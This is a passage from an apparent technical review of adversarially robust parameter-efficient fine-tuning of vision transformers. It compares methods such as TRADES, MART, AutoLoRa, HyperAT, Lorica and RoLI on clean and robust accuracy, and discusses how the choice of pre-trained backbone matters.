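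Alongside a sweep over learning rates, a second experiment would help to separate the effects of capacity and speed. It would replace the change that SAFT makes to each matrix with its best rank-32 approximation, then test the network again. If the network kept its robust accuracy, the low-rank form would not be what limits robustness. When Lv and colleagues trained with TRADES, LoRA was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack, so a low rank doesn't always limit robustness.

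SAFT is no faster than full fine-tuning, because the backward pass still computes every gradient before the mask discards most of them. Wang et al. suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads instead, which hardware could exploit. He et al. already select whole blocks for language models, and report using 67% less GPU memory than full fine-tuning.

The mask also goes out of date. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the saliency after one epoch, the new selection shared 96% of its weights with the original mask, but the overlap fell to 56% by epoch 10 and stayed near that level. They didn't try reselecting the weights during training. The method's clean accuracy is below that of full fine-tuning in every setting except TRADES, and on TinyImageNet it is also below LoRA's (54.40% against 55.53%).

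## How can clean accuracy be kept?

To keep clean accuracy while training adapters against attacks, researchers have tried changing the training loss, reserving some weights for clean images, merging several adapters, and retraining part of the finished network on clean images.

Clean accuracy is easy to raise if robustness is allowed to fall, so a method improves the trade-off only if it gains noticeably more on one measure than it loses on the other. A few results meet this standard. The most convincing come from HyperAT, in which Lv and colleagues generate several adapters together and then merge them.

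### Changing the loss

An adapter can be trained with any adversarial loss, and the choice of loss can change its clean accuracy by almost 20 points. The table shows how clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack changed for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 when three groups replaced the plain loss, computed only on adversarial images, with TRADES, MART or DKL. Each pair lists the change in clean accuracy first.

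| New loss | Source | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Wang and colleagues | +1.20 / +0.22 | +6.75 / −0.63 |
| TRADES | Lv and colleagues | −1.52 / −0.46 | −1.50 / +1.82 |
| MART | Wang and colleagues | −9.13 / +3.57 | −12.85 / −0.63 |
| MART | Lv and colleagues | −3.77 / −1.40 | −5.43 / −0.07 |
| MART | Yuan and colleagues | +0.82 / +0.76 | +0.71 / +0.88 |
| DKL | Lv and colleagues | −2.11 / +0.66 | −4.42 / +3.15 |

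In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, TRADES raised LoRA's clean accuracy from 79.51% to 86.26%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.63% to 38.00%. TRADES may have done this by correcting poor training rather than by reducing the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. As discussed earlier, LoRA may have been undertrained with the plain loss, and TRADES trains directly on clean images.

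In Lv and colleagues' experiments, LoRA already had 87.87% clean accuracy under the plain loss. Switching to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points. A different weight on the robustness penalty in TRADES could also explain why the two groups' models moved in opposite directions.

MART did badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With LoRA, its clean accuracy was only 66.66%, almost 20 points below that of TRADES, and both methods scored 38.00% under AutoAttack. With full fine-tuning, MART was nine points less accurate than TRADES on clean images but 3.6 points more robust. Testing LoRA with PGD-20 alone would have made MART look more robust than TRADES, at 42.31% against 40.22%. One likely reason for the low clean accuracy is that MART, unlike TRADES, has no term that rewards the right answer on a clean image.

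Yuan and colleagues found no such drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With MART, LoRA reached 84.82% on clean images and 46.01% under AutoAttack, and their extended adapter, FullLoRA, reached 87.99% and 47.66%. All four figures are higher than with the plain loss. Oddly, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, clean accuracy and accuracy under each of four attacks all rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. A loss that reweights difficult images would normally affect clean and robust accuracy differently, as it did for the other two groups. On CIFAR-100, MART did lower LoRA's clean accuracy, from 63.91% to 61.70%, while raising robustness by 0.8 points. FullLoRA gained on both measures there too.

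No loss function in the table helps LoRA consistently across papers. TRADES is the safest choice on this evidence, because it never lowered LoRA's results by more than 1.5 points on either measure.

### Separate weights for clean images

TRADES asks the same weights to serve clean and adversarial images at once. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, argue that these two demands pull the weights in different directions and make training unstable. They measured the pull with cosine similarity. If g_c is the gradient of the clean loss and g_a the gradient of the robustness penalty, the similarity is

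$$\frac{g_c\cdot g_a}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the gradients equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Xu and colleagues found that it was very low with a TRADES-style loss on DTD, a collection of texture photographs.

A low value need not mean a conflict. A small step of size η against the sum of the two gradients changes the clean loss by about

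$$-\eta\left(\|g_c\|^2+g_c\cdot g_a\right)$$

If the product g_c · g_a is negative, the robustness penalty undoes some of the progress on clean images. If it is zero, the two objectives don't interfere to first order. Even unrelated gradients are usually almost at right angles in a network with millions of weights, so only a clearly negative similarity would show that the objectives conflict. Xu and colleagues describe the directions as orthogonal and sometimes conflicting.

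TWINS, an earlier fine-tuning method, had higher gradient similarity and higher robust accuracy than the TRADES-style loss. But TWINS also reuses statistics saved from pre-training, and that alone could explain its robustness.

AutoLoRa sends the two kinds of image through different weights. Write W for the main network's weights and BA for an adapter:

1. PGD perturbs each image x into x′ to fool the main network.
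2. The clean image passes through W + BA. The loss on it updates A and B but leaves W alone.
3. The perturbed image passes through W by itself. The loss on it updates W, and it includes a penalty when the output differs from what W + BA gives for the clean image.
4. After training, the program discards BA and keeps W.

The full loss, with h for the network's output, is

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h_{W+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h_W(x'),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{KL}}\big(h_W(x'),h_{W+BA}(x)\big)$$

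where ℓ_CE is the usual classification loss and ℓ_KL the KL divergence. The adapter acts as a teacher. W gets no gradient from the clean loss, but it still learns about clean images by imitating the adapter's answers to them. The separation isn't complete, because both branches share the final classification layer, which still receives both gradients.

Training adjusts the weights in this loss automatically. If s is the adapter branch's accuracy on clean training images, then

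$$\lambda_1=1-s^{\alpha}$$

where α is a fixed exponent. At the start s is low, so almost all the weight is on the clean loss and the adapter learns quickly. As s rises, the weight moves to the adversarial images. With α = 1 and s = 0.8, the clean loss counts for 0.2 and the adversarial loss for 0.8. The other factor, λ₂, also grows with s, up to a maximum of 6, so the main network imitates the adapter more closely once the adapter's answers are worth imitating.

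The learning rate starts at 0.01. At set epochs the program looks at robust accuracy on held-out images, and if progress has stalled it halves the rate and returns to the best weights so far. Xu and colleagues borrowed this rule from AutoAttack, which adjusts its step size in a similar way. (One of their two conditions, as printed, halves the rate unless accuracy fell in more than three quarters of the epochs. AutoAttack's version counts improvements, so this is probably a misprint.)

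AutoLoRa uses a low-rank adapter but saves no memory or time, because it still trains every weight of the main network. At ranks up to 8, the adapter adds less than 5% to the number of trainable weights. Xu and colleagues report that AutoLoRa achieves higher robust accuracy than TWINS on a range of tasks, without the search over settings that TWINS needs for each task. They used convolutional networks that were already robust before fine-tuning.

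AutoLoRa did worse on a vision transformer. When Lv and colleagues ran it with ViT-B on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.70% accuracy on clean images and 46.44% under AutoAttack, while full fine-tuning with the plain loss reached 87.22% and 48.55%. AutoLoRa was ahead only under PGD-20 (52.46% against 50.25%), which again gave a more favorable result than AutoAttack. The comparison may be unfair to AutoLoRa if, as seems likely, the ViT-B started from ordinary pre-trained weights. Even so, it provides no evidence that separating the gradients protects clean accuracy.

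In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2023) train one classification token for clean images and another for adversarial ones, and share the rest of the vision transformer between them. In ViT-B, each token makes up about a thousandth of one per cent of the network's parameters.

A deployed network can't tell whether someone has tampered with an image, so whoever runs it has to settle on one token for everything. It can be a mixture of the two:

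$$t=(1-c)\,t_{\text{clean}}+c\,t_{\text{adv}}$$

The operator can change c without retraining, from 0, which favours clean accuracy, to 1, which favours robustness. Yuan and colleagues say the method has good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and describe the mixing as a way to balance the two. A robustness test has to attack the mixture in use, because an attack computed for one token may be weak against another. AutoLoRa could in principle offer similar control if one kept the adapter and used W + cBA, with c between 0 and 1, instead of discarding it.

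### Merging adapters

Since each loss has its own strengths, Lv and colleagues try to combine four of them (the plain adversarial loss, MART, TRADES and DKL). The obvious approach is to train an adapter with each loss and average the results, which takes four times as long as training one. HyperAT trains all four in the same number of epochs. It relies on a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network:

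1. For each batch, the program picks one of the four losses at random and generates adversarial images for it.
2. The hypernetwork receives learned vectors that identify the loss, the layer and the position of the weight matrix within the layer. It returns the matrices A and B for that place.
3. The loss on the batch updates the hypernetwork and the vectors. Most of the pre-trained weights stay frozen.
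4. After training, the hypernetwork produces one adapter for each loss, and the program averages the four.

A variant, HyperAT+, replaces the plain average with learned merging weights, one for each loss in each layer. It sets these weights in seven short steps on a few training images, using a loss that combines clean accuracy with a robustness penalty. Taking more than seven steps made the model worse.

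All the results below are for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, in the same paper:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, plain loss | 87.22 | 50.25 | 48.55 |
| LoRA, plain loss | 87.87 | 48.63 | 47.25 |
| LoRA, MART | 82.44 | 52.30 | 47.18 |
| LoRA, TRADES | 86.37 | 51.69 | 49.07 |
| LoRA, DKL | 83.45 | 54.21 | 50.40 |
| Average of four separately trained LoRAs | 88.76 | 50.81 | 46.70 |
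| HyperAT | 85.54 | 53.93 | 50.29 |
| HyperAT+ | 85.96 | 54.66 | 50.47 |
| HyperAT, rank 32 instead of 16 | 87.83 | 53.55 | 50.51 |

Averaging the separately trained adapters gave higher clean accuracy and lower accuracy under AutoAttack than any of the four had alone. Lv and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that HyperAT is better, because adapters trained together can learn from one another. But HyperAT scores 3.6 points higher than the averaged adapters under AutoAttack and 3.2 points lower on clean accuracy, so on these two measures it mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness.

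Simple algebra may explain why the separate adapters lost robustness. If one averages the A matrices and the B matrices and then multiplies, the result is

$$\Big(\tfrac14\sum_i B_i\Big)\Big(\tfrac14\sum_j A_j\Big)=\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{i,j}B_iA_j$$

Averaging the A and B matrices of four adapters separately gives a product with sixteen terms, twelve of which combine one adapter's B with another's A, although the two were never trained together. Averaging the products BᵢAᵢ instead avoids these terms, but changes that point in different directions still partly cancel. With either method, the merged change tends to be smaller than the originals, which leaves the network closer to its pre-trained weights. This would raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. Adapters from a shared hypernetwork probably make more similar changes, so averaging would shrink those changes less.

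The comparison with DKL is better evidence that HyperAT reduces the trade-off. LoRA trained with DKL alone was about as robust as HyperAT under AutoAttack (50.40% against 50.29%), but HyperAT's clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Before merging, HyperAT's four adapters scored between 49.15% and 50.21% under AutoAttack and averaged 85.04% on clean images. The merged model scored slightly higher than the best adapter under AutoAttack and half a point above the adapters' average on clean images. These margins are small, and each comes from a single reported run.

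At rank 32, HyperAT beat full fine-tuning with the plain loss by 0.6 points on clean images and 2.0 under AutoAttack. No other ViT-B result on CIFAR-10 from these three groups matches it on both measures. But even at rank 16, HyperAT has 18.26 million trainable weights, about twice as many as the LoRA models in the table. A fairer test would give LoRA with TRADES or DKL the same number of trainable weights. The hypernetwork is not needed after training, and the merged adapter is an ordinary LoRA that can be added to W.

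HyperAT also beat full fine-tuning with the plain loss on CIFAR-100, reaching 66.04% on clean images and 27.22% under AutoAttack, against 65.43% and 25.90%. HyperAT+ was little better than HyperAT on either CIFAR dataset, but on Imagenette its accuracy was 2.4 points higher on clean images and 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack.

The choice of losses matters more than how many there are:

| Losses combined in HyperAT | Clean | AutoAttack |
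|---|---|---|
| Plain + MART | 85.68 | 48.21 |
| Plain + TRADES | 86.56 | 49.60 |
| Plain + DKL | 83.10 | 50.38 |
| Plain + TRADES + DKL | 86.20 | 50.15 |
| Plain + MART + TRADES + DKL | 85.54 | 50.29 |

Adding TRADES to the plain loss and DKL raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2. Adding MART to those three losses lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1. MART therefore had no clear benefit here, which is consistent with its poor results for LoRA in the same paper.

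### Retraining some layers on clean images

Another approach makes the network robust first, then recovers clean accuracy with ordinary training on clean images. The aim is to train only the layers that matter little for robustness, because training the whole network this way would bring back the brittle features that adversarial training had removed.

Gen-AF, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, 2024), tries to keep clean accuracy in its second stage. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method uses a set of adversarial images to compute a loss for each layer, which indicates how sensitive robustness is to that layer. It then unfreezes the layers with the lowest loss and trains them on clean images while the others stay frozen.

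Qi and colleagues compared Gen-AF with TRADES on a ViT-B trained jointly by 15 clients. On CIFAR-10, Gen-AF scored 3.3 points higher on clean images (53.42% against 50.12%) and 2.3 points higher under PGD (45.73% against 43.39%). On the traffic signs of GTSRB, its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of TRADES, but its robustness was 0.8 points lower. Gen-AF also uses its own training method in its first stage, so the choice of layers may account for only part of these differences.

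Choosing layers one at a time can fail because two layers that are harmless separately may do damage together. To test this, Qi and colleagues unfroze several combinations of layers in the robust models of their 15 clients and trained each combination on clean images. Combinations with a low total loss tended to preserve robustness, but the one with the lowest total was not always the best choice. The gain in clean accuracy varied widely and did not follow the ranking by total loss.

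Their own method, Lorica, therefore learns which layers to reopen together. After the first phase has produced a robust model, the program merges the adapter into the network and gives every layer r a gate z_r between 0 and 1:

$$w_r^{\text{eff}}=w_r+z_r\,\Delta w_r$$

Here w_r are the layer's weights after the first phase and Δw_r is the change from further training. A gate at 0 keeps the layer as it was, and a gate at 1 lets it change freely. The program alternates between two steps. It trains the weights briefly with the gates fixed, then fixes the weights and adjusts the gates to minimise

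$$J=\mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}+\lambda_3\Big[\sum_r z_r-K\Big]_+$$

The last term is a penalty that applies only when the gates open more than K layers, and β sets the weight given to robustness. The minus sign is puzzling because, if L_rob is the usual loss on adversarial images, minimising J would favour layers that damage robustness, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Either the sign is a misprint or L_rob measures robustness itself.

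Once the gates have settled, the program selects the layers with the K largest gates, resets the weights to their values from the first phase and trains only those layers on clean images. Qi and colleagues report that this phase clearly improves clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, and that it does better than Gen-AF's second stage. Unlike adapter training, it needs memory for the full gradients of the layers it trains, though the budget keeps their number small.

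### The trade-off as a dial

Lorica's settings show how much robustness costs at different points. Qi and colleagues varied what they call the PGD strength in training, apparently the number of attack steps, for ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

| PGD strength | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.54 | 50.66 |
| 5 | 61.83 | 54.59 |
| 10 | 60.83 | 57.52 |
| 15 | 57.37 | 59.12 |

Going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points without lowering clean accuracy. Going from 5 to 10 raised robust accuracy by another 2.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Going from 10 to 15 raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained thus rose from about a third of a point to more than two points.

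On the other datasets, robustness was dear over the whole range. The table gives the change from the lowest strength to the highest:

| Data | PGD strength | Change in clean | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 → 15 | −4.17 | +8.46 |
| STL-10 | 3 → 20 | −4.82 | +2.46 |
| GTSRB | 3 → 20 | −4.01 | +2.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 → 20 | −3.07 | +2.04 |

Raising the factor β trades clean accuracy for robustness only up to a point. At β = 1, the CIFAR-10 model reached 61.47% on clean images and 51.35% under attack. At β = 5, it lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 6.2 points of robustness. At β = 20, clean accuracy fell to 57.43%, while robust accuracy, at 57.17%, was no higher than at β = 5. Opening more layers in the second phase did not reliably improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 60.83% with a tenth of the layers open and 59.85% with three tenths, but on STL-10 it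 rose by a point.

These figures are useful for comparing settings, but they are a poor measure of how robust the models are. At the default settings, the CIFAR-10 model scores 57.52% under PGD and only 54.26% under FGSM, which should be the weaker attack. This is another sign that the PGD test was too weak. A stronger attack could change the measured trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as well as the scores.

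Speeding up training can also unintentionally trade robustness for clean accuracy. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the patch-dropping method AGAT raised LoRA's clean accuracy from 84.11% to 86.34% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.13% to 39.68%, a loss of 2.4 robust points for every clean point gained. Reducing the number of attack steps looks like a better way to save computation. If PGD strength does mean the number of steps, then by the earlier count a LoRA update with five steps takes a little over half the computation of one with ten. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, this reduction lowered robustness by 2.9 points and raised clean accuracy by one point.

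## Does the starting model matter?

The starting model matters more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, because LoRA leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10, starting from either ordinary or adversarially pre-trained weights. Adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy by 8.6 points with LoRA, but by only 1.2 points with full fine-tuning.

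The backbone is the pre-trained network without its classification head. A standard backbone comes from ordinary training and a robust backbone from adversarial training. Wang and colleagues started all their LoRA comparisons from standard backbones, while AutoLoRa starts from a robust one.

### What a frozen backbone preserves

There are three routes to a robust classifier, and freezing the backbone does something different in each:

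- Adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone. The frozen weights keep their useful features and their brittle ones, and the adapter has to counteract the brittle ones.
- Ordinary fine-tuning of a robust backbone. No attacks are needed, so training is cheap. The adapter starts at BA = 0, which gives the network the backbone's robust features at first, but nothing in the loss keeps them robust.
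- Adversarial fine-tuning of a robust backbone. The adapter starts from robust features, and the loss penalises changes that make them brittle.

Freezing the backbone weights W guarantees only that removing the adapter restores the original backbone. It does not by itself protect robust features, because each adapted layer computes with W + BA, and the adapter's update BA can grow until it dominates W.

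Linear probing, which trains the classification head and nothing else, gives a stronger guarantee. If h(x) is the backbone's output and V the head's weight matrix, a perturbation δ changes the class scores by

$$V\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big),\qquad\text{with length at most}\quad \|V\|\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|$$

Training changes only the head, V, so an attacker can't move the features any further than before. The new head can still amplify that movement, and it can only use features that the backbone already has.

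### How ordinary fine-tuning changes robustness

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured how robustness changed during ordinary fine-tuning of a standard ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. They used no adversarial examples in training. They tested robustness with PGD-15 at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and early in training they tested every 50 updates.

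On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, most methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates, but robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near update 400 and fell to about 10% by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the new weights first learn to use the pre-trained features, then learn brittle features of the new data that provide the last gains in accuracy.

To compare methods, they plotted each checkpoint's clean and robust accuracy and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both. These points form a frontier. Extending its two ends to the axes encloses an area, and a larger area means a better trade-off. They compared seven methods on five datasets, including CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds.

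| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (trains only the bias terms) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter (inserts small layers) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter (a compressed Adapter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA³ (rescales activations) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
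| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

LoRA beat Adapter and lost to BitFit on every dataset. It beat Compacter only on the two CIFAR sets. Among the seven methods, it ranked from second on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to sixth on Caltech256.

Li and colleagues attribute the change in the methods' ranking to task difficulty. They argue that because all ten CIFAR-10 classes occur in ImageNet-21K, adjusting the biases is enough and leaves the deeper features unchanged. Telling 200 kinds of bird apart requires finer detail, which they say favours methods that change the attention layers. The table only partly supports this explanation. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets, while LoRA and Adapter, which also work at the attention layers, do worse than both.

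The area is also an unreliable guide to the finished model. It can't exceed the highest clean accuracy times the highest robust accuracy. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.25, that limit is about 0.23, which is LoRA's score on Caltech256. A brief peak in robustness can therefore produce a large area even if most of the robustness is lost by the end of training.

Li and colleagues also adapt the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues into a calculation in which changing more weights makes a classifier rely on weaker features. The calculation starts with a weight of 1/d on each of d weak features and adds another 1/d to k of them. They give the variance of the score as (k + d)/d², but doubling a feature's weight quadruples the variance it contributes, so the total should be (d + 3k)/d². With k = d, every weight doubles and the classifier's decisions don't change. The calculation therefore gives no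 reason to expect full fine-tuning to be less robust, whatever the experiments find.

The sixth dataset, DomainNet, has images of the same kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and clip art. After fine-tuning on one style, accuracy on the others rose and levelled off instead of peaking and collapsing. This accuracy averaged 73% for full fine-tuning and 61% for linear probing.

### Standard and robust backbones compared

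Hua and colleagues tested all three routes with PGD-10 at 8/255. Their robust backbones came from a public collection and had been adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K at 4/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network and data | Trained part | Standard backbone, adversarial fine-tuning | Robust backbone, ordinary fine-tuning | Robust backbone, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
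| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | All weights | 87.91 / 50.45 | 97.58 / 9.57 | 89.32 / 51.62 |
| | LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 97.80 / 21.58 | 90.03 / 56.28 |
| | Head only | 52.99 / 0.21 | 89.57 / 19.87 | 84.42 / 35.81 |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | All weights | 52.82 / 25.91 | 80.02 / 6.41 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| | LoRA | 1.01 / 1.07 | 84.85 / 6.49 | 75.22 / 45.16 |
| | Head only | 53.80 / 0.50 | 82.85 / 32.72 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
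| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | All weights | 87.54 / 51.79 | 98.66 / 0.92 | 93.02 / 59.12 |
| | LoRA | 80.55 / 47.67 | 98.49 / 13.51 | 90.02 / 56.88 |
| | Head only | 42.13 / 1.62 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | All weights | 62.71 / 34.77 | 87.89 / 0.16 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| | LoRA | 0.29 / 0.28 | 87.24 / 1.49 | 77.02 / 50.25 |
| | Head only | 25.92 / 0.60 | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

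Ordinary fine-tuning of a robust backbone gave the best clean accuracy but lost most of the robustness, except when only the head was trained. LoRA kept more robustness than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but almost none on Caltech256. Freezing the backbone does little to protect robustness when training doesn't include attacks.

With adversarial fine-tuning, starting from a robust backbone improved both clean and robust accuracy for every method in the table. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, LoRA's robust accuracy was 2.8 points below that of full fine-tuning when both started from the standard backbone, but 4.7 points above it when both started from the robust one. Hua and colleagues used a small adapter for this, with rank 16 on the query and value projections only. It has 0.59 million weights on ViT-B, an eighth as many as the adapter that Yuan and colleagues trained.

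LoRA scored only 1.01% clean accuracy on Caltech256 with ViT-B, probably because optimisation failed. A lack of capacity can't explain the collapse, because LoRA also trains the head and could have matched linear probing's 53.80% with its low-rank update BA at zero. Hua and colleagues searched over learning rates, but their list of chosen settings has no separate entries for standard backbones.

More pre-training data did not replace adversarial pre-training. LoRA reached 41.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it started from CLIP, less than from the standard ImageNet backbone, even though CLIP was pre-trained on a much larger collection of captioned images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K made ordinary ViTs more robust but Swins less robust.

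### Linear probing and robust linear initialisation

On Caltech256, linear probing was the most robust method when starting from a robust backbone, although it trains the fewest weights. With Swin-B, it kept 47.10% robust accuracy after ordinary training, and adversarial training added only 7.4 points. Full fine-tuning kept only 0.16% after ordinary training, so it had to relearn nearly all its robustness through adversarial training. Hua and colleagues conclude that linear probing works because it doesn't distort the backbone's robust features.

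Linear probing does badly when the starting model's features don't suit the task, as on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning across 51 models, first on clean accuracy after ordinary training and then on robust accuracy after adversarial training. The two comparisons had a correlation of 0.896. This suggests that an adversarial probe will probably do well if an ordinary linear probe comes close to ordinary full fine-tuning, which takes less computation to check than adversarial training. The correlation may be less certain than it looks, because each model appears in several of the data points.

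Which method does better also depends on the perturbation budget. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing beat LoRA under AutoAttack (73.5% against 63.3%) at 4/255, the budget used in pre-training, but fell slightly behind (30.9% against 32.4%) at 8/255.

Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) combines linear probing with further training:

1. Put a random head on the robust backbone and train only the head on adversarial images.
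2. Keep that head, add an adapter that starts at BA = 0, and train both on adversarial images.

A random head sends meaningless gradients into the adapter at the start. A trained head avoids this. The table gives clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy for Swin-B:

| Data | Linear probing | LoRA, random head | LoRA, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 90.02 / 56.88 | 92.23 / 58.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 71.98 / 34.83 | 72.87 / 35.18 |
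| Caltech256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.02 / 50.25 | 81.79 / 54.50 |
| CUB-200 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 64.74 / 29.65 | 68.88 / 26.77 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 84.63 / 39.24 | 91.20 / 46.76 |

RoLI raised LoRA's average clean accuracy by 3.7 points and its robust accuracy by 2.2, but robustness fell on CUB-200. On Caltech256, RoLI performed about the same as linear probing, so the adapter contributed practically nothing. The large gain on Stanford Dogs should also be given less weight, because the dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, on which the backbone was trained.

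Hua and colleagues write that they set both A and B to zero for RoLI. Taken literally, this would stop the adapter from learning, since the gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor. The CIFAR-10 result is far above linear probing, so the adapter must have learned on that dataset. Setting only B to zero would have been enough to start the adapter with no effect on the model.

RoLI helped full fine-tuning more than it helped LoRA. With a randomly initialized head, full fine-tuning averaged 48.3% accuracy under AutoAttack across the five datasets, and LoRA averaged 50.6%. With RoLI, full fine-tuning rose to 57.0% and LoRA to 53.7%. Part of LoRA's apparent advantage on robust backbones therefore arose because the random head hurt full fine-tuning.

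RoLI needs two rounds of adversarial training. Training the first head on clean images instead takes less compute, but it lowered LoRA's robust accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on Caltech256.

### Getting more from a standard backbone

Later work qualifies the claim that robust pre-training is necessary. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that training with a fixed perturbation size delays learning of the new task. At 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256 and until after epoch 30 of 50 on Aircraft, a set of 100 aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

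Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually. At epoch t, training uses α(t)ε, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains first on clean images, then on increasingly strong attacks. The results below are for full fine-tuning at 4/255, tested using ten-step PGD with an automatically adjusted step size. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network.

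| Data and network | Standard, fixed budget | Standard, rising budget | Robust, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ViT-B | 6.40 / 2.80 | 58.60 / 13.20 | 63.00 / 43.30 |
| Aircraft, Swin-B | 7.70 / 4.80 | 73.80 / 32.00 | 74.00 / 56.50 |
| Aircraft, ConvNeXt-B | 7.60 / 4.50 | 78.40 / 38.00 | 78.30 / 62.00 |
| Caltech256, ViT-B | 68.14 / 41.64 | 78.73 / 41.69 | 78.67 / 57.73 |
| Caltech256, ConvNeXt-B | 83.27 / 61.54 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 85.20 / 67.11 |

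The rising budget brought clean accuracy close to that of the robust backbone or above it. Robust accuracy remained 6 to 30 points lower.

Ngnawé and colleagues did not test LoRA, but LoRA's collapse on Caltech256 looks like the same problem. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) provides some evidence that a gradual approach also helps adapters. Training LoRA on a CLIP ViT-B/16 with plain PGD reduced clean accuracy on Oxford Pets from 80.99% to 4.80%. On Caltech101, a smaller relative of Caltech256, a gradual curriculum raised adversarial accuracy from 61.01% to 72.86%.

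With enough training, a robust backbone may not be the best choice. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 backbones with two losses on six small datasets, ranking them by accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and three kinds of attack. Robust backbones took the top three places both in linear probing and in full fine-tuning for 5 epochs. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned with TRADES came first, and the highest-ranked robust backbone came ninth.

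That comparison is not quite even, because the winner was pre-trained on ImageNet-22K and all five robust backbones on the smaller ImageNet-1K. The study also did not test LoRA. The linear probing result is the more relevant one because LoRA also freezes the backbone, but LoRA can change features that a linear probe can't.

### When a robust backbone is worth obtaining

A robust backbone is most useful when the adapter will be trained against attacks, training data or time is limited, and several tasks can share the network. It is less useful when there is enough computation for long, well-tuned full fine-tuning. There is little reason to use a robust backbone if nobody is likely to attack the classifier.

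Robust pre-training lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports clean accuracies of 69.10% for ViT-B and 74.36% for Swin-B, and *EasyRobust* (2025) reports 75.05% for Swin-B. Yuan and colleagues' ordinarily trained ViT-B had 85.79%, about 17 points higher than the robust ViT-B, although the training recipes differ.

Much of this loss does not have to carry over to a new task. Ordinary LoRA training on the robust ViT-B reached 97.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within the range that other groups report for standard backbones. Under adversarial fine-tuning, LoRA's clean accuracy was 7.6 points higher with the robust backbone than with the standard one.

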